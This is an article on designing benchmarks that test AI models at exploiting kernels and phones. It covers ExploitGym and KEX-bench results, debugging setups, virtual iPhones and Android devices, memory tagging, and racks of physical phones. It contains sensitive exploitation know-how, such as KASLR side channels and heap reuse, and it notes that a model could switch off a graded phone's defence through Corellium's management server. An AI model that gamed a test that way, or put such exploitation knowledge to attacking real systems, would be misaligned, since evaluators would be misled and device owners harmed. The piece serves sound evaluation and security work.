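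kernelCTF submissions are valuable to a benchmark because each comes with a working exploit. Wang and colleagues therefore know that those vulnerabilities were exploitable in Google's configuration, which they don't know for much of ExploitGym. People and AI agents together reduced each exploit to a minimal input that only triggers the flaw. However, Google requires participants to publish their exploits, so a model may have read the solution in training.

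syzbot finds bugs automatically. It builds the main Linux branches, feeds them unusual sequences of requests and reports the crashes to the kernel's mailing lists. Nogikh, Potapenko and colleagues (2024), in *Syzbot BoF*, put the total at about 12,300 findings since 2017. For many bugs, syzbot also publishes a reproducer, a small program that triggers the crash. Wang and colleagues selected serious memory errors and data races on ordinary PC processors, removed duplicates and checked that each reproducer still worked.

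syzbot was an obvious source because much of the target comes ready-made. Google's *Reproduce a bug with syzbot's downloadable assets* lists a bootable disk image, the compiled kernel, its build configuration and a file of debugging symbols. Google deletes these files 30 days after developers fix the bug or mark it invalid, so anyone building a benchmark from patched vulnerabilities has to save them in time or rebuild them.

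*Syzbot 7 years of continuous kernel fuzzing*, a presentation at the Linux Plumbers Conference (2023), notes that many old kernel revisions don't build or boot with syzbot's configuration without later fixes. It also warns that a reproducer may be unreliable or trigger several unrelated bugs, so benchmark builders must check that each reproducer triggers the bug in the task description.

A syzbot crash, like a ClusterFuzz crash in V8, may be of little use to an attacker. Wang and colleagues combine their kernel results from the two sources, so it isn't clear whether the models did better on the vulnerabilities that people had already exploited.

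### How the build changes what an attacker can reach

Linux has thousands of build options, and each distribution chooses its own settings. In the older kernelCTF rules, Google disabled a fast input/output interface called io_uring on the main target but enabled it on the Container-Optimized OS target. It treated nftables, which filters network traffic, in much the same way. A vulnerability in either feature could therefore be in both targets' source code but exploitable on only one.

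Removing a single kernel feature can change a benchmark considerably. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents KEX-bench, which includes 20 Linux vulnerabilities. Eight are in netfilter, the code that contains nftables, and most of those eight would be absent from targets built without nftables.

Openwall (2026) shows how the conditions vary for one vulnerability across current distributions.

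| System | Why the standard version was safe | What made it exploitable |
|---|---|---|
| Linux Mint 21.3 | Its kernel lacked a later change that the attack needs | Installing an optional newer kernel |
| Oracle Linux 8, 9 and 10 virtual machine images | The images lacked the necessary kernel modules | Installing and loading the modules |
| Ubuntu 26.04 | A security policy restricted user namespaces | Turning the restriction off |

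On Linux Mint, the older kernel was the safe one, so a tester who assumes that an old version is an easy target could set an impossible task. Distributions copy individual changes into older versions without adopting the rest of a newer one. A test record that lists only "Linux 5.15" therefore omits which changes the kernel includes, and those changes decide the result.

Google's older reward rules offered $21,337 for an exploit of the main target and another $20,000 if it worked without user namespaces. Google evidently expected their absence to be a serious obstacle, even for professionals who could choose their own vulnerability. In ExploitGym, the vulnerability is chosen in advance.

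### Results with defences off and on

With KASLR off and user namespaces allowed, GPT-5.5 exploited 22 of the 193 kernel vulnerabilities and Mythos Preview exploited 12. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 exploited one each, and the other three models exploited none. When Wang and colleagues reran the successful cases with KASLR on and user namespaces blocked, GPT-5.5 succeeded on eight, Mythos Preview on three and GPT-5.4 on one.

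GPT-5.5 led on kernels, which is surprising because Mythos Preview had the most successes in ExploitGym overall. GPT-5.5 also kept more than a third of its kernel successes with defences on, compared with roughly one in seven for ordinary programs and one in nine for V8. One possible reason is that KASLR is a weak barrier against an attacker who can already run code on the machine. Wang and colleagues saw models bypass it with known methods, including side channels, which reveal addresses through indirect signs such as timing.

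Some successes may have been lost because the tasks became impossible. If an ordinary user can reach the vulnerable code only through a user namespace, the rerun measured whether the attack was possible, not how well the model could get past a defence. Wang and colleagues changed both settings together and don't report how many vulnerabilities remained reachable. A fairer test would have changed the settings separately and counted only the tasks whose vulnerabilities were still reachable.

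Chance probably also explains some of the fall, so KASLR and the namespace restriction probably don't account for all of the 64% of kernel successes that GPT-5.5 lost. Jang and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 five times on their 25 Linux tasks with a proof of concept provided. It solved between eight and 13 tasks per run, about 41% on average, but solved 21 different tasks at least once. If it had the same 41% chance of solving every task, it would fail well over half of its earlier successes on a rerun, even with the same defences. Some tasks are easier than others, so the true loss from chance would be smaller.

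### Why models did worse on kernels

Wang and colleagues give four reasons for the low kernel scores. One is that all programs on the machine share the kernel's heap, the memory from which it allocates objects. An exploit often depends on placing one object next to another, or on placing a new object in memory the kernel has just freed. Other processes allocate from the same heap all the time and can disrupt this layout.

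Many kernel vulnerabilities are also race conditions, flaws that appear only when two operations overlap in a particular way, and the attacker cannot fully control the timing. In *Patch-to-PoC* (2026), AI agents reproduced more than half of 100 kernelCTF vulnerabilities, but races and bugs that depend on when the kernel frees memory were particularly difficult. Exploiting these bugs would be harder still, because reproducing a bug only requires triggering it.

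A change in kernel version or configuration can also move objects around in memory or add a check that stops an exploit, so a model usually has to adapt published work to the target kernel.

The last reason is that debugging information is scarce. A kernel crash may leave nothing running that can record what happened, and ExploitGym did not supply tools designed for exploitation.

*No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili et al., 2026) describes a human submission to kernelCTF that shows several of these problems. It exploited a race condition in Linux's networking code that had survived more than four years of automated testing and review. Claude Opus 4.6, the model used for the paper's Linux work, helped find the bug, and an agent worked out the cause within several hours. The agent then spent two days trying to get past a kernel check that killed the exploit's process before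 it could reuse the freed memory. A human expert found a way around the check and later corrected the agent's choice of objects for arranging memory. The agent then completed the exploit, which won $10,000.

Bajaj and colleagues conclude that exploiting complex vulnerabilities in a hardened Linux kernel still takes human expertise at critical steps. That may be right for Opus 4.6, but it is weak evidence about newer models, because OpenAI reports that Astra took over a hardened operating system without technical help.

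### What each debugging tool reveals and changes

Debugging tools can supply much of the information that a crashed kernel fails to record. Some barely affect the target, but others change its speed or where objects are placed in memory, and either change can determine whether an exploit works.

| Tool | What it reveals | Effect on timing | Effect on memory layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine's debugger connection | The processor's state and the kernel's memory, from outside | Breakpoints pause the machine; little effect otherwise | None from the connection itself |
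| Kernel's own debugger (KGDB) | Much the same, while enough of the kernel still works | Breakpoints pause every processor core | Small, because the kernel must include extra code |
| Symbols | Names of functions, layouts of objects and matching source lines | None when kept in a separate file | None when kept in a separate file |
| Serial log | Kernel messages and the report printed at a crash | Heavy logging can slow the kernel | Little |
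| Crash dump | A copy of memory after the crash | Little before the crash | Small if the kernel reserves memory for the dump; none if the host makes the copy |
| KASAN, a detector of memory errors | The illegal access, and often where the kernel allocated and freed the memory | Substantial slowing | Large, because it adds padding and delays the reuse of freed memory |

Connecting a debugger through the virtual machine is usually the most convenient option. QEMU lets GDB, a common debugger, pause the virtual machine and read its memory without any debugging code in the target's kernel. KGDB runs inside the kernel, so it can fail when the kernel is badly damaged. Its main advantage is that it also works on physical computers.

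Breakpoints are awkward for race conditions because pausing the kernel at a chosen instruction may prevent two operations from overlapping or make them overlap more often than usual. A model that tunes a race this way may produce an exploit that works only under the debugger. Reading a crash dump afterwards avoids this problem. According to *Making syzbot reports more developer friendly*, a Linux Plumbers Conference presentation, a memory image and the kernel's symbols should help developers investigate crashes for which syzbot couldn't produce a reproducer. Some of these crashes come from subtle races or from conditions that built up in the kernel over time, according to Google's syzbot documentation.

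Letting the model read the target's serial log can accidentally weaken KASLR. Linux crash reports often contain kernel addresses, and some errors kill only the offending process and leave the kernel running. The model may then learn from the log where KASLR put the kernel on the current boot. An ordinary user on a well-configured system can't read those messages. A tester who wants KASLR to be a real obstacle should therefore keep the log from the model, even if the grader needs it.

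KASAN is the most useful tool for understanding a memory error, but leaving it on in the target can break exploits that would work on a normal kernel. It adds padding around objects and delays the reuse of freed memory so that it can detect invalid memory accesses. Many exploits need objects to be close together and freed memory to be reusable immediately, so the memory layout they rely on may never occur on a KASAN kernel.

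It is unclear whether ExploitGym's kernel targets included KASAN. The sample crash in Google's syzbot guide comes from a KASAN kernel, and the reporting advice for syzkaller, the tool that generates syzbot's tests, is for developers to enable many debugging options. Wang and colleagues rebuilt their ordinary programs without detectors like KASAN. For syzbot's vulnerabilities, they describe checking each reproducer against the corresponding kernel but do not mention a similar rebuild. If the kernel targets still included KASAN, many would have been much harder to exploit than the kernels people use, and the kernel scores would understate what the models could do.

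### An instrumented copy and an untouched target

A tester can avoid most of these side effects by giving the model two machines. The first has a debugger, symbols, logs and any extra checks the model enables. The second runs the kernel as users receive it, with no debugging access, and the model passes only if its exploit works there. Lee and Brumley took a similar approach in ExploitBench, letting the model alter its own copy of V8 but grading it on unaltered binaries.

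A model can use the copy to find facts that also hold on the target. For example, KASLR normally moves the main part of the kernel by a single random amount, so the distance between two functions is the same on every boot, and the model can measure it with a debugger on the copy. The model still has to find where the kernel is on the target, because the debugger shows only the copy's addresses.

A KASAN build is best for finding out what the vulnerability does, and an exact copy of the target's kernel is best for getting the exploit to work, so the model may need both. The exact copy should also have the same amount of memory, number of processor cores and startup options as the target. The physical computer can matter too. Google warns that a syzbot reproducer may fail on someone's own machine because its speed or instruction set differs from the cloud machines where syzbot found the bug.

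In ExploitGym, the model gets a launch script and the build materials and can install standard software packages, so it could try to assemble a debugging setup itself. *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026), a benchmark for repairing kernel crashes, puts the time to compile and test one kernel patch at 30 minutes or more, which would be at least a quarter of ExploitGym's two-hour limit. A tester who supplies a ready-made debugging copy of the kernel saves the model that time and measures exploitation more directly.

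KEX-bench comes much closer to this. Its Linux tasks give the model GDB, symbols, object layouts, kernel logs and a KASAN build, and each attempt runs in a fresh virtual machine as an unprivileged user. For tasks that involve the heap, though, Jang and colleagues load their own module into the graded kernel to create the objects that the model has to read or change.

With these tools and the patch, but no proof of concept, Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 25 Linux tasks in KEX-bench. In ExploitGym it exploited one kernel vulnerability out of 193. This gap does not show how much debugging access helps, because KEX-bench requires only a primitive, such as leaking a kernel address, whereas ExploitGym requires enough control to read the flag. KEX-bench also supplied the patch, which ExploitGym withheld, and used vulnerabilities selected to suit each primitive.

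Debugging access also doesn't help much if the model uses it badly. Jang and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 in two coding tools, Claude Code and OpenCode, with the same debugging tools, prompt and limit on calls. Given a proof of concept, the model solved 19 of the 25 Linux tasks in Claude Code and ten in OpenCode. On the ten tasks it solved only in Claude Code, it ran 48 attempts there and 160 in OpenCode. The coding tool probably affected how well the model used feedback from a failed attempt to improve the next one.

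Many real attackers have both a live target and a copy they can debug. Anyone targeting a standard Linux distribution can download the same kernel and its symbols and study them in a virtual machine for as long as they like. Similarly, kernelCTF participants can develop an exploit on their own computers and then run it against Google's live target. A test that gives a model an instrumented copy is therefore realistic for these cases.

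Giving the model the exact build is less realistic for a company's private kernel, or for a device whose maker doesn't release its software. Someone attacking a server remotely may not even know which version it runs. A test for that situation should withhold the exact build, or at least require the exploit to work on several builds the model hasn't seen.

### Windows and Apple kernels

Microsoft doesn't publish the source code of Windows, so a model has to study the compiled kernel and drivers. It can translate them into approximate source code with a decompiler, and Microsoft provides symbols for many of its components. Microsoft also supports kernel debugging, usually from a second computer.

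KEX-bench reproduces that arrangement with two virtual machines per Windows task. One runs the vulnerable version of Windows, and the other runs Microsoft's debugger, WinDbg, which connects to the first over a virtual network. Unlike in the instrumented-copy arrangement, the model has to succeed on the machine that is under the debugger, and ordinary users don't run Windows with a kernel debugger connected. Running the exploit again on a copy with debugging turned off would show whether it depended on debugging.

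Opus 4.6 did much worse on Windows than on Linux.

| Opus 4.6 in KEX-bench | Linux (25 tasks) | Windows (20 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered a fault, without a proof of concept | 21 | 5 |
| Built the required primitive, without a proof of concept | 14 | 1 |
| Built the required primitive, with a proof of concept | 23 | 8 |

On Linux the model usually triggered a fault, though it sometimes couldn't turn the fault into anything useful. On Windows it usually failed before triggering one. Jang and colleagues caution against treating this gap as an effect of the operating system. Every Windows task requires the model to write a chosen value to a chosen address, while the Linux tasks require other primitives. The tools, checks and limits on calls also differ. Missing source code is another plausible explanation, since it is harder to find a path to a vulnerable function in a decompiled driver.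 A tester could isolate the effect of source code by giving the model a Linux kernel with its source withheld.

Windows targets are also harder to share. Jang and colleagues released scripts for building theirs, but licensing prevents them from distributing the Windows images, so other testers have to supply their own.

Apple publishes the source code for the core of its kernel, XNU, but not for many of its drivers. Bajaj and colleagues found that the published source lags behind the version on people's devices, and that Apple had already fixed some of the bugs their agents discovered in it. A target built from that source may therefore contain vulnerabilities that Apple's users no longer have. A tester can let the model read the source but should run the exploit against the kernel that Apple ships.

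The agents also found a reproducible memory error in a closed-source Apple driver by working from decompiled code. In one run the decompiler was unavailable, so the model used a simple disassembler and still found problems. Evidently, a model can find vulnerabilities without source code, though Bajaj and colleagues did not test whether it could exploit them.

Limited debugging access on Macs is a further obstacle. Bajaj and colleagues checked suspected XNU bugs on a KASAN kernel, so outside researchers can use memory-error detection. Apple has also offered symbols and debugging kits for Macs. But for Macs with Apple's own processors, its developer documentation has described inspecting a stopped kernel, not setting breakpoints in a running one. A model could learn from a crash on those Macs but couldn't follow an exploit step by step as it can on Linux or Windows.

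## Virtual phones and what they leave out

A virtual iPhone gives a tester more control over a running Apple kernel than Apple offers on its recent Macs. Corellium is a commercial service that reproduces phones in software. It lets researchers pause running processes, alter the kernel and view the requests that apps make to it, according to the US appeals court ruling in *Apple Inc. v. Corellium, Inc.* (11th Cir. 2023). But the virtual phone runs on a server, which lacks some of a real phone's chips. Some of the missing chips would stop an attack, and others run code that an attacker could exploit.

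ExploitGym has no phone targets. Wang and colleagues list iOS, Android and Windows among the systems it doesn't cover. Android uses a Linux kernel, as ExploitGym's kernel targets do, but a phone adds drivers from its chip makers and confines each app in a sandbox. ExploitGym's kernel scores are therefore weak evidence of how a model would do against an Android phone.

### Simulators, emulators and virtual machines

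A simulator, such as the one in Apple's developer tools, runs a phone app on the host computer's own operating system. In a guide it has since retired, Apple described its Simulator as behaving like a standard Mac app. Apple's *Running your app on simulated or physical devices* warns that simulators "don't replicate the performance or features of a physical device". An app in the Simulator uses the Mac's kernel, just as a container uses its host's, so there is no iOS kernel to attack.

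An emulator runs the phone's real operating system by translating each processor instruction into instructions the host can run. QEMU does this when it runs without KVM. This lets a computer run phone software built for a different type of processor, but the translation slows the software down.

Google's Android Emulator can translate instructions, but people now mostly use it as a virtual machine, according to Linaro's *Run Android using QEMU*. Linaro develops software for Arm processors, the kind in nearly all phones, and its engineer could not get the emulator to start an Arm version of Android 7.0 or later on a Windows or Linux PC. A tester using a typical PC therefore gets Android compiled for PC processors. Any machine code in the model's exploit would be useless on a phone, and the target lacks the defences that Arm builds into its processor designs.

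A virtual machine on an Arm computer avoids both problems, because the host's processor runs the phone's instructions directly. Cuttlefish, Google's virtual device for people who work on Android itself, can run this way. It also runs on PCs, where it has the same weakness as the Android Emulator. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Cuttlefish virtual Android devices*, Cuttlefish has "full fidelity" with the Android framework, the layer of system services that apps use, but users should expect differences in the code that deals with hardware. Testers can build Cuttlefish from the same source code as a particular Android version, even one customised by a phone maker. That makes it a better target than the Android Emulator, which Google designed for app developers, with many features for their work.

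Corellium also runs virtual machines on Arm processors. Its *Mobile Vulnerability Research* (2023) describes the company's own hypervisor (the program that runs virtual machines) on Arm servers from Amazon and Ampere. Customers mainly pay for research tools and for the imitation of Apple's hardware that iOS needs to start. Corellium's Android phones are less distinctive. The company builds them from Google's public Android code, so they are closer to Cuttlefish than to a Samsung phone.

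A free virtual iPhone has also been available since early 2026. According to Positive Technologies' *Method for launching a virtual iPhone described* (2026), researchers noticed in late 2025 that the software for Private Cloud Compute, Apple's servers for AI requests, referred to a component called vphone600ap. *vphone-cli*, by a developer known as Lakr233, uses parts of that software to start iOS 26 in a virtual machine on a Mac. Because the host processor is Apple's own, this setup should be closer to an iPhone than an Amazon server is.

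### What a virtual phone reproduces

The table compares a non-jailbroken iPhone on Corellium with Cuttlefish. "Approximated" means that a substitute does the part's job, but some exploits require a closer match.

| Part of the phone | Virtual iPhone on Corellium | Cuttlefish |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel | Approximated: Apple's kernel, adapted to other hardware | Approximated: Android's kernel, without the phone maker's additions |
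| Graphics | Approximated: drawing in software, for some apps | Approximated: a generic virtual graphics device |
| Vendor drivers | Mostly omitted | Omitted |
| Modem | Omitted | Omitted: at most a simulated modem |
| Secure processor | Approximated: some of its software, without the chip | Approximated: software in place of the chip |
| Verified boot | Omitted in part: Corellium turns off firmware validation | Approximated: no phone maker's keys or start-up chip |
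| Pointer authentication | Reproduced, at least on some models | Depends on the host; absent on PCs |
| Memory tagging | Omitted as a defence: the instructions run but the checks are off | Depends on the host; absent on PCs |

Corellium makes a virtual iPhone by modifying the firmware file that Apple publishes for each version of iOS. For example, it changes the trust cache, a list of programs that iOS accepts as genuine, so that researchers can install tools that a normal iPhone would refuse to run. Corellium has also supported KASLR on its virtual phones for years.

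Corellium's customers can choose a jailbroken virtual iPhone, which has Apple's restrictions loosened and administrator access built in. Corellium's *iOS* documentation lists weaker sandboxing and code signing among its features. These phones are good for practice, but they weaken or remove barriers that a model is supposed to overcome in a test of a full exploit chain. The phone used for grading should not be jailbroken or include Corellium's optional helper program, which gives a model something to attack that no real iPhone contains.

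The phone's management tools need the same care. Corellium's *Release 7.14.0* notes, from 2026, announce a hosted server through which AI agents can operate virtual phones. A model that can use this server to change the graded phone's settings may be able to switch off a defence instead of defeating it.

Graphics support is still limited. Until 2026 Corellium's virtual iPhones had no version of Metal, the interface through which iOS apps use the graphics chip, and Apple's Maps app wouldn't open. Corellium has since added a software version, designed first for apps built with the Flutter toolkit. More apps now open, but an app that draws in software probably exercises little of the driver for Apple's graphics chip.

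Corellium's virtual iPhones have no modem, Bluetooth or short-range radio for contactless payments, and testers can't sign in to iCloud or download from the App Store. The modem is a separate processor that handles signals from the mobile network, so an attacker may be able to reach it without the user touching anything. A test on a virtual iPhone can begin with a web page or an app that the tester installs, but not with a phone call or a signal from a nearby device.

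Apple's secure processor, the Secure Enclave, protects encryption keys even from the iPhone's own kernel. It has its own region of memory, encrypted with a new random key each time the phone starts. Corellium advertises tools for debugging the Secure Enclave's software, but its virtual iPhones run on servers, which lack the chip's physical separation and the keys that Apple builds into each phone. This hardly matters if the goal is to take over an unlocked phone from a web page, but it removes the main obstacle to getting data out of a locked one.

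Verified boot is a chain of checks in which each startup stage confirms that Apple, or the Android phone's maker, approved the next one. Virtual iPhones break this chain because they have to load altered software. Lakr233 offers three versions of the free virtual iPhone. The one closest to normal iOS needs 41 patches to the startup software, and the jailbroken one needs 112. An exploit that survives a restart on one of these phones might not survive on a real iPhone, where the intact chain may reject the attacker's changes.

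A virtual iPhone can include pointer authentication, a hardware defence that adds a cryptographic signature to a memory address. The processor checks the signature before it uses the address, so an attacker who overwrites the address also has to produce a valid signature. Apple introduced this defence with the A12 chip in 2018. Corellium turned it on for the virtual iPhone 12 and later fixed a crash that it caused on the virtual iPhone 14, so a tester should confirm that it is working on the chosen model.

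### Memory tagging and a success that wouldn't transfer

Memory tagging is probably the most important gap between a recent iPhone and its virtual copy for exploit tests. Apple introduced Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE) on the iPhone 17 and iPhone Air in September 2025. MIE protects the kernel and more than 70 other system processes, and Apple includes it in chips from the A19 and M5 onwards.

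Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* explains that when a program asks for memory, the system labels that memory with a secret tag and puts the same tag in the pointer it returns. The processor compares the two at each access. If the program runs past the end of its memory into an adjacent allocation, the tags differ and the processor blocks the access. The system also changes the tag when it reuses freed memory, so an old pointer to that memory stops working.

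Arm's original design lets phone makers report tag mismatches late, which gives an attacker a moment to act before the program stops, whereas Apple always checks immediately. Apple also keeps different types of object in separate areas of memory, a software defence that predates the tags, and uses tags to separate small objects of the same type. Further measures stop an attacker from learning the tags.

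Apple's attack team worked on the design from 2020 to 2025. The team tried to rebuild exploit chains that spyware companies had used against iPhones and could not restore any of them, even by substituting new vulnerabilities. Tagging doesn't stop some flaws, such as an overflow from one part of an object into another, but Apple says these are rare. Apple was assessing its own product, and its team's failure doesn't prove that a 2026 AI model would fail. The result is still good reason to expect that many exploits that work without tagging would fail with it.

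Corellium added the iPhone 17 in release 7.7, in 2025. It promised customers support for MIE in its announcement, but according to the release notes, the virtual iPhone 17 accepts the tagging instructions without checking the tags. Researchers can watch iOS use the instructions, but Corellium acknowledges in the notes that they can't evaluate the protection. The company added the iPhone 18 in release 7.14 without announcing any change to this.

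Suppose a tester asks a model to exploit an iOS kernel flaw on a virtual phone, where the kernel keeps using an object after freeing it. The model places a second object of the same type in the freed memory, the kernel uses the old pointer, and the model eventually gains control. If the tester reports that the model broke into an iPhone 17, the report overstates the model's ability. On a real iPhone 17, the second object would have a new tag while the old pointer still had the old one, so the processor would block the access and stop the exploit.

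The result still has some value because an iPhone 16 also lacks memory tagging, so the exploit might well work on one running the same version of iOS. The tester would have done better to choose a virtual iPhone 16 from the start and limit the claim to that model.

The tester can catch this mistake before the test by compiling a small program with Apple's tagging option turned on and having it deliberately access memory past the end of an allocated block. If the program keeps going on the virtual iPhone 17 and crashes on a real one, the virtual phone isn't enforcing the tags.

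Leaving out memory tagging is realistic for most Android phones. Apple notes that Google offers it to people who opt in to a programme for users at high risk, so a typical Android user doesn't have it on. A tester who wants tagging on Android can use an emulator such as QEMU, whose generic Arm machine can check tags in software even if the host's processor can't. Emulation is slow, though, and the emulated machine still won't be a copy of any phone on sale.

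### A missing driver and a route the model never sees

Nearly every Android app needs to draw on the screen, so Android lets even sandboxed apps send work to the graphics driver. On a real phone, the chipmaker supplies that driver, and part of it runs in the kernel. If that part has a flaw, a malicious app may be able to go straight from its sandbox to the kernel.

Cuttlefish has no phone maker's graphics driver. *Android Virtualization*, a set of slides by Delva, a Google engineer, describes how Google moved Cuttlefish to virtio, a standard family of virtual disks, network cards and other devices. These work the same way on any host, which is convenient for developers, but phone makers' drivers will not run on them.

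Suppose a tester takes ten kernel vulnerabilities from the security bulletins for one phone, and four of them are in its graphics driver. Cuttlefish doesn't include that driver, so only the other six can be exploited there. If the model exploits three, a score of three out of ten would understate its ability. The tester should report three out of six and list the other four as untested. On the real phone, the model might have exploited anywhere from three to seven.

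The problem is worse when the model has to find its own vulnerabilities, because the tester then has no list of impossible tasks to remove from the score. If the model searches Cuttlefish for two days and finds nothing, it may have missed a flaw in the shared kernel code, or the only flaw it was capable of finding may have been in a driver that Cuttlefish doesn't include.

Virtual hardware also adds code that phones don't normally use. A model that takes over the kernel through the driver for a virtual disk or graphics device has shown skill in kernel exploitation, but it hasn't found an attack that works on a phone. Someone has to read the exploit and check which driver it used before counting it as a success against Android.

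### Timing and races

A virtual phone can change how often the two operations in a race condition overlap. Its processor cores are virtual, so the host may pause one to run something else while another continues. Depending on its timing, a pause can spoil the attempt or, if it is long enough, give the attacker extra time.

Phones usually combine fast cores with slower ones that save power, and they slow down as they get hot, while the cores in a server are usually identical and well cooled. Testers can also set the number of cores on Cuttlefish and some of Corellium's phones, and a race condition that needs two cores may be nearly impossible to win on a virtual phone with one. An emulator distorts timing even more, because some instructions take much longer to translate and run than others.

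Small differences in timing between a virtual phone and a real one can matter a lot when a failed attempt may crash the phone. In an invented example, suppose that each attempt on a virtual phone has a 1% chance of success and a 0.1% chance of crashing the kernel, and that the exploit tries again after any other outcome. It will succeed before it causes a crash about 91% of the time. If the real phone's timing lowers the chance of success to 0.1% per attempt and leaves the risk of a crash unchanged, that figure drops to 50%. The real phone's timing could just as easily raise the chance of success. For any exploit that involves a race, the tester should measure the success rate on a real phone.

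Timing can also reveal secrets. Processors guess which instructions will come next and start on them early, and a wrong guess can leave small delays that an attacker can measure. In Apple's first version of pointer authentication, an attacker could use these delays to find a valid signature. Apple cites research in which similar delays on Google's Pixel phones exposed memory tags and let attackers get past tagging in Chrome and the Linux kernel. These leaks depend on the chip's design, so a virtual Pixel running on a server's processor probably wouldn't have the same leak, and a model couldn't discover or use it there.

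### Who may run a virtual iPhone

Android's source code is public, so Cuttlefish is fairly simple to use legally. iOS is proprietary, and Apple spent four years in court trying to stop Corellium from selling virtual iPhones. Apple had earlier offered about $23 million for Corellium, but the two companies couldn't agree on a price.

Apple sued Corellium in August 2019, accusing it of copying iOS and its icons and wallpapers, and of helping customers infringe Apple's copyright. Apple also made a claim under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law against bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. Corellium replied that its copying was fair use, an exception in US copyright law that covers purposes such as research. Apple objected that Corellium did not require customers to report the flaws they found, so criminals could use the product to look for vulnerabilities, according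 to 9to5Mac's *Apple vs Corellium virtual iPhone lawsuit settled after 4-year battle*.

A district court accepted the fair use defence in December 2020 but left the DMCA claim for a trial. As Law Street Media's *Apple Files Appeal After Partly Settling Corellium Copyright Dispute* reports, the two companies partly settled in August 2021, before the trial could take place, and Apple then appealed against the copyright decision.

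In May 2023 the Eleventh Circuit agreed that Corellium had made fair use of iOS. The judges gave weight to the research features that Corellium had added, such as the ability to halt processes and copy a phone in a chosen state. They also found that the product did little harm to the market for iOS. The omissions that make the virtual phone a less faithful target helped Corellium on the question of market harm, because it had argued that no ordinary consumer would buy a phone that couldn't make calls, receive texts or take photos.

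The judges sent the claims about icons, wallpapers and customers back to the lower court. That August the Eleventh Circuit (2023) refused to rehear the case and called the product "moderately transformative", meaning it added something new to what it copied. The companies settled the remaining claims in December 2023, and MacDailyNews' *Apple and Corellium settle four-year court battle* (2023) reports that they didn't disclose the terms.

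The ruling makes it reasonably safe for a tester in the United States to use Corellium for security research, but the court did not publish the opinion as a precedent, so it doesn't bind later panels of the same court. Other countries have their own rules on copying. No court decided whether Corellium had broken the DMCA. The ruling does not give anyone a licence to build another virtual iPhone. Somebody who uses the free virtual iPhone is patching Apple's software and running it under different conditions, and would need separate legal advice about Apple's licences. Apple itself offers approved researchers a physical device, the Apple Security Research Device, which lets them study iOS without first having to break its defences.

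Testers who want a supported virtual iPhone therefore depend heavily on one supplier, Corellium. Cellebrite, which sells tools for extracting data from phones, completed its purchase of Corellium in December 2025, with permission from the US committee that reviews foreign investments (Cellebrite, 2025).

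## Physical phones as test targets

A retail phone has the memory tagging, graphics driver and modem that a virtual phone lacks, so a tester doesn't have to guess how their absence affected the result. But a physical phone has no snapshots, so the tester has to erase it or reinstall its system software to return it to its original state. If an exploit has damaged the phone, someone may first have to press its buttons by hand.

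### Running phones in a rack

Each phone can host only one attempt at a time, so an automated test needs several. Testers mount them in a rack and connect each one by USB cable to a controller, a computer that prepares the phones, starts the attempts and collects the results. Irregular lists device racks and repeatable resets among the requirements for its phone tests but has not described how it built them. The general methods are well established, because app developers have tested their software on racks of phones for years.

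A phone's USB cable carries both power and data. A USB hub with switchable ports lets the controller disconnect and reconnect a phone, which often revives a failed connection. The phone stays on while disconnected, though, because it has a battery. To restart a frozen phone, somebody normally has to hold down its buttons, so an unattended rack needs small motors to press them or wires soldered to the button contacts. Some labs replace the battery with an external supply that the controller can cut. Removing the battery also avoids the swelling that batteries can develop after months on charge.

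On Android, the controller usually sends commands through a debugging connection that most owners never switch on. This connection gives more access than an ordinary app has, so the tester should reserve it for the controller and give the model only the starting point that the task specifies, such as an installed app.

For most tasks, the phone can join a private wireless network that contains only the model's computer and the test's own services. A task that begins with a text message also needs a mobile network. The tester can use a real one or run a small base station inside a box that blocks radio signals, so strangers' phones don't connect to it. OpenAI says that Irregular tested Astra without access to the public internet. This is harder with iPhones because reinstalling iOS requires a connection to Apple. The controller could connect to Apple's servers between attempts and disconnect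 before the next one starts.

To detect a hung phone, the controller sends it a short query at regular intervals. If the replies stop, the controller has to identify the cause. A phone whose kernel has crashed usually restarts by itself and soon replies again, but its uptime has reset. A phone stuck in its startup software often appears on the cable as a different kind of device. A frozen phone or one with a flat battery doesn't appear at all. The controller typically reconnects the cable first, then forces a restart, then reinstalls the system, and, if nothing works, marks the phone for a person to examine.

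If the controller acts too soon, it may interrupt an exploit that has merely kept the phone busy, but if it waits too long, a frozen phone uses up the time for the attempt. A controller that wiped the phone after every restart would also make some of Irregular's tasks impossible, because they require the model's access to survive a restart.

Erasing the user's data between attempts is faster than reinstalling the system, and it is enough if the exploit didn't change the system software. The tester can't easily confirm this after a kernel exploit, so a full reinstallation is safer. The controller then has to complete the welcome screens, join the network, install the test's apps and place a new flag.

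Sometimes the phone doesn't start again. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Use Verified Boot*, an Android phone checks its system software at startup and checks the larger parts again as it reads them. If the startup check fails, the phone can't start. If a later check fails, the phone restarts and shows an error screen. The project's *Boot flow* recommends that the phone switch itself off if nobody presses the power button within 30 seconds. The controller has no access to the screen, so it can detect only that the phone has disconnected.

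An interrupted update can cause similar trouble. Many Android phones keep two copies of the system so they can return to the old version if the new one doesn't start. But if the phone has already recorded the new version as the oldest it will accept, the old copy won't start either. The Android Open Source Project therefore has phones confirm the new version works before they update this record.

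### Why an old version may be impossible to reinstall

To test a model on an n-day, the tester needs a version of the operating system from before the fix. On an iPhone, the tester can install that version only while Apple still approves it.

Apple's *Secure software updates* explains that each installation begins with a request to Apple's server, containing a cryptographic fingerprint of each part of the software, the number that identifies the phone's chip, and a random number. If Apple still permits that version, the server adds the chip number to the fingerprints and signs the result. The phone checks the signature when it starts. The chip number keeps an approval from working on another phone, and the random number keeps anyone from saving it for a later installation. Once Apple stops signing a version, nobody can reinstall it by the normal route, even on a phone that ran it the day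 before.

Apple does this to stop attackers from installing an old version with known flaws, but it also limits testers. A phone already running the old version keeps working, and the tester can erase its data between attempts without changing the version. But if an attempt damages the system software, the tester can install only a newer version, which probably lacks the vulnerability. Suppose a tester has ten such phones and one attempt in 50 forces a reinstall. The phones would last about 500 attempts, and each replacement would have to be a phone still running the old version.

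Virtual iPhones are more practical for testing known iOS vulnerabilities because Corellium has turned off firmware validation. Physical iPhones are better for testing whether a model can break into the current version, which the tester can always reinstall.

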